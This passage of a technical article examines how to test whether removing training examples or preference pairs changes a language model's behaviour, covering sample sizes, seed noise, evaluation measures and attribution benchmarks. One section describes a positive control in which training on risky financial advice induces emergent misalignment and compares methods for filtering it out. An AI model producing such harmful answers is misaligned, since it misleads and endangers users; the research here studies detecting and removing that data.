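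Two more controls test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as a null test, which should find no difference. The equivalent for retraining is to compare models trained on identical data with different seeds. The method that paper builds on also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. Planted pairs can serve as positive controls for retraining, as the goblin pairs did for Dolci.

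### How many test pairs it takes

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's 1.5% gain from pruning shows how easily a test can be too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population, so a model's score is an estimate with a standard error. If two models each have an accuracy near 60%, and each is tested on its own 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is

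$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}}\approx0.022$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in either direction, or ±4.3 points, so a 1.5-point gain can't be reliably distinguished from noise. A true gain of that size would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. When it was, the measured gain would be at least 4.3 points, nearly three times the true gain.

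For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that four results in five land above that threshold. Solving for the number of test pairs gives Miller's formula:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a single test item. Without pairing, $V$ is $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. Detecting a gain of 0.015 then requires almost 17,000 test pairs per model, about twice as many as Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had for training.

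Testing both models on the same preference pairs requires fewer pairs, because those that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. $V$ is then roughly the share of pairs that only one of the two models ranks correctly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models on common benchmarks and found that the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, which halves the number of preference pairs needed. Two models that start from the same checkpoint and share 90% of their training data probably disagree less often than this, so the last row assumes that they disagree on 10% of the preference pairs.

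| Comparison | $V$ | 95% interval with 1,000 test pairs | Test pairs needed to detect 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.48 | ±4.3 points | 16,700 per model |
| Paired, by Wang's rule of thumb | 0.24 | ±3.0 points | 8,400 |
| Paired, 10% disagreement | 0.10 | ±2.0 points | 3,500 |

Even in the most favorable row, 1,000 pairs are too few.

### Noise from answers, prompts and training runs

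A model always ranks a fixed test pair the same way, but its answers to the same prompt can vary. Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers per prompt makes the comparison much more precise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

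Extra responses can't replace extra prompts, though. The OLMo 2 experiment used 100 responses to each of 120 prompts. If a model's chance of complying varied evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, the standard error of its compliance rate would be about 2.7 points. Treating the 12,000 responses as independent would give 0.46 points, which is far too low. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

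Differences between training runs are a separate source of noise. If accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, then with three seeds per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 0.82 points, even with unlimited test pairs. The smallest gain the test could reliably detect would be about 2.3 points, and detecting a 1.5-point gain would take at least seven seeds per condition. Wang points out that repeated runs all use the same questions, so their spread doesn't show how much the result would change with other questions.

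Trying many rankings and cutoffs also makes a false positive more likely. Four rankings and three removal sizes give 12 comparisons, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level by luck is 46%. In a public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The developer should name the main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

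A claim that general ability did not decline needs its own standard, because a noisy test can easily miss a real loss. The developer could decide beforehand that a loss of up to 2 points is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval for the change in score stays above −2. An unpaired test on 1,000 questions with an interval of ±4.3 points couldn't support the claim even if the two scores were identical.

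### How the measure can decide the verdict

The same retrained model can look better or worse depending on the measure. The clearest case is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is a stricter test than whether the implicit margin is positive. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets.

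The score also depends on whether one adjusts for response length. The probability of a response falls with every added token, and chosen responses tend to be longer. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO had a ranking accuracy of 42%, which is below chance, when responses were compared by total probability, and 54% when they were compared by average log-probability per token.

Chen and colleagues also show how the DPO loss can fall without correcting any rankings. Let $a$ be the trained model's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Let $c$ be the reference model's lead in the other direction, its log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The implicit margin is then

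$$m=\beta\,(a+c)$$

The model ranks the pair correctly when $a$ is at least zero, which requires a margin of at least $\beta c$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 50, the margin has to reach 5, and the loss has to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007. A $c$ of 50 isn't extreme, since it averages 0.25 per token over a 200-token answer. In a DPO run that trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the margins of pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

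They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 of the model's responses. The two rose together early in training. As the parameters moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the model's ability to write, which it acquired mostly in pretraining.

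The choice of measure could change the conclusion of a removal experiment. Suppose that removing a group of pairs keeps a model closer to its reference model late in training. Its ranking accuracy might fall while its win rate rises, so the pairs would seem helpful judged by ranking accuracy but harmful judged by win rate. Different versions of the win rate can also disagree, as the raw and length-controlled rates did when Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on easy pairs.

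*Preference learning made easy* argues that win rate is the only measure grounded in preference data alone. According to its proof, any other measure either conflicts with the preferences or ignores how likely the model is to produce the responses. Ranking accuracy ignores this likelihood, since a test pair may contain two answers that the model would almost never write. This is a good reason to judge a model by its own answers. But a general win rate could easily miss a change in one narrow behavior, so the test for flattery should measure how often the model flatters. Ranking accuracy takes little compute and is still useful for monitoring a training run.

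### Removing SFT examples from OLMo 3

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare several attribution methods with random removal across a range of ordinary behaviors. It covers SFT examples, not preference pairs.

Rosser and Lee started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on math, code, instructions and reasoning. To save compute, they trained only a rank-64 LoRA adapter, on a 1% sample of the model's SFT data (about 25,000 examples). They chose seven behaviors that seemed to appear during SFT: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, validating users' feelings, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. They tested each behavior with 100 questions and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the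 responses.

They ranked the examples separately with EK-FAC, a probe, a score based on shifts in activations, and a language model that read every example. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

For most behaviors, no method clearly did better than random removal. The exception was refusal, where the probe and the language-model judge worked best. In a longer experiment on presenting both sides, removing more and more examples in the order given by the judge reduced the behavior, but random removal reduced it just as fast. Deleting every bold marker from the training examples didn't work either. The model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

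General ability needs checking because a failed training run can look like a successful removal. This happened when the probe's top examples for ethical frameworks were removed. The training run largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviors too.

Rosser and Lee also ran a positive control. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which bad advice on one subject leads to harmful answers on unrelated ones. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

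| Method | Risky-advice examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Perfect removal, using the known sources | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Removing the examples EK-FAC selected reduced misalignment by about a third compared with removing nothing. But removing random examples reduced it by a quarter, even though half of the remaining data was still risky advice. With 800 test answers per model, the difference between the two reductions could easily be chance.

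The number of planted examples a method finds also doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them. EK-FAC found slightly more than the activation score did, yet the model retrained without the examples it flagged gave twice as many misaligned answers. The examples it missed may have mattered more, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

In the control, the probe and the judge found a known, concentrated cause, so their failures on ordinary behaviors are unlikely to come from a general fault in these methods. The control does not support the same conclusion for EK-FAC.

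### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The effects may be spread so thinly over the SFT data that no removable group of examples is responsible. Or the model may have learned the behaviors before SFT, as part of an assistant character that almost any SFT data brings out.

They lean toward the second explanation. OLMo 3's mid-training data already includes the Tulu 3 collection, which also went into its SFT data. Training on only coding problems or only reasoning problems produced most of the behaviors. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," made it behave more like the SFT model, and for some behaviors this closed the whole gap. Neither the narrow training nor the "Okay," opening increased refusal, but the model began to refuse when they added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding-only data.

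That addition test is good evidence that the examples can teach refusal. A control with the same number of random examples from the full dataset would show whether the ranking was needed to find them, since a random sample would also contain some refusals.

The evidence isn't conclusive for every behavior. In another experiment, both models continued SFT responses that had been cut off just before a behavior appeared. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviors by itself, but validation of feelings and refusal seemed to come from SFT. Filtering reduced only refusal, so it is still plausible that the effect on validation of feelings is spread thinly across many SFT examples. When training started from a model without mid-training, filtering at 10% reduced validation of feelings somewhat, which suggests that mid-training also contributes to it.

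The small setup limits what the negative results can show. A low-rank adapter trained on 1% of the data may mostly bring out existing abilities, while full training on all the data could teach new ones. Only 49% of the adapted model's answers passed a check for usable, in-role assistant answers, compared with 98% for the released SFT model. The tests also used only 100 questions. For a yes-or-no behavior near 50%, that gives an unpaired 95% interval of about ±14 points for the difference between two models, so a result of "no better than random" rules out large effects but not moderate ones.

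Preference training may be easier to study this way. The SFT model is already an assistant, so a change during DPO is less likely to be a side effect of becoming one. Removing preference pairs worked in the OLMo 2 experiment, but that experiment also concerned refusals, the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter. It is therefore weak evidence about whether filtering preference pairs would work for flattery or formatting.

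Their second explanation is also a reason to measure the SFT model first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families. Where it holds, filtering preference pairs can't remove the original cause.

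### Comparing predictions with retrained models

A developer who tests one ranking learns about one behavior in one dataset. Benchmarks try to measure how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining in general. The most common one is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each. They then compare the measured results with the sums of the examples' scores:

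$$\text{LDS}=\text{Spearman correlation between}\ \sum_{d\in S_j}I(d)\ \text{and}\ v(\theta_{S_j}),\qquad j=1,\dots,M$$

The score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the subsets and about 0 for an uninformative one. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the usual practice of training several models on each subset with different seeds and averaging their results.

Too few seeds make a method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, express this with a ratio $\lambda$, the variance caused by random seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. With $R$ seeds per subset, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks to

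$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The table applies this formula to their median values of $\lambda$, for a method whose true correlation is 0.5.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Observed with one seed | Observed with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small images | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

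The image models started from random parameters and the language models from pretrained ones, which may explain much of the difference. DPO also starts from a trained model, so its seed noise might be low. But these figures come from leaving out half the data. If the examples' effects simply added up, leaving out a random 1% would reduce the variance between subsets by a factor of about 25 and raise GPT-2's ratio to about 10, so small removals need many more seeds.

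Vary and colleagues estimated the seed noise from two runs per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias from using few subsets. On the image data, the score from 32 subsets was then as accurate as the score from 96 had been.

Even accurate methods leave much unexplained. Averaging EK-FAC scores from ten GPT-2 models gave an LDS of 0.464. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS can't test whether a method captures interactions between examples, because it adds up their individual scores. Near-copies of a preference pair, for example, interact strongly. Random subsets also rarely contain a high concentration of top-ranked examples, so a method could predict their results well and still be wrong about the few thousand pairs that a developer wants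 to delete.

The brittleness test is closer to that decision. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as counting how many of the most influential examples must be removed to flip a prediction. A developer could instead count how many preference pairs must be removed to cut flattery by half. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that such tests, like the LDS, typically require hundreds or thousands of training runs.

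### Benchmarks built on practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this computation by testing how useful the scores are for three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their source. No method was best at all three, and simple methods often did as well as attribution.

In one test, each method chose instruction examples from Tulu 3 for fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, three random selections scored 60.9%, 59.4% and 60.2%. LESS scored 60.0% and gradient similarity 58.4%, while RDS+, which compares activations and takes about half the compute, scored 62.4%. The random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, so a study with only one random baseline could have reported either a gain or a loss for LESS, depending on which selection it used.

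The toxicity task mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data included distractors, which resembled the unsafe examples but contained safe responses, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one.

| Method | Without distractors | With distractors |
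|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The attribution methods often flagged the safe refusals as unsafe, evidently because they responded to the subject and style of the text. Retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest still made the model safer.

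In older fact-tracing benchmarks, a keyword search could do well because the supporting examples used the same words as the model's answer. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training examples, such as Microsoft with Google, to remove this overlap. Attribution then did better. For Pythia-1B, LESS found 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 31% for the keyword search.

DATE-LM and the experiments by Vary and colleagues don't include preference pairs. A benchmark for preference pairs could reuse the idea of distractors, which occur naturally in preference data. For example, two pairs can contain the same dangerous request, with the refusal marked as chosen in one and rejected in the other. A method that responds only to the topic would give both pairs similar scores, although they push the model in opposite directions.
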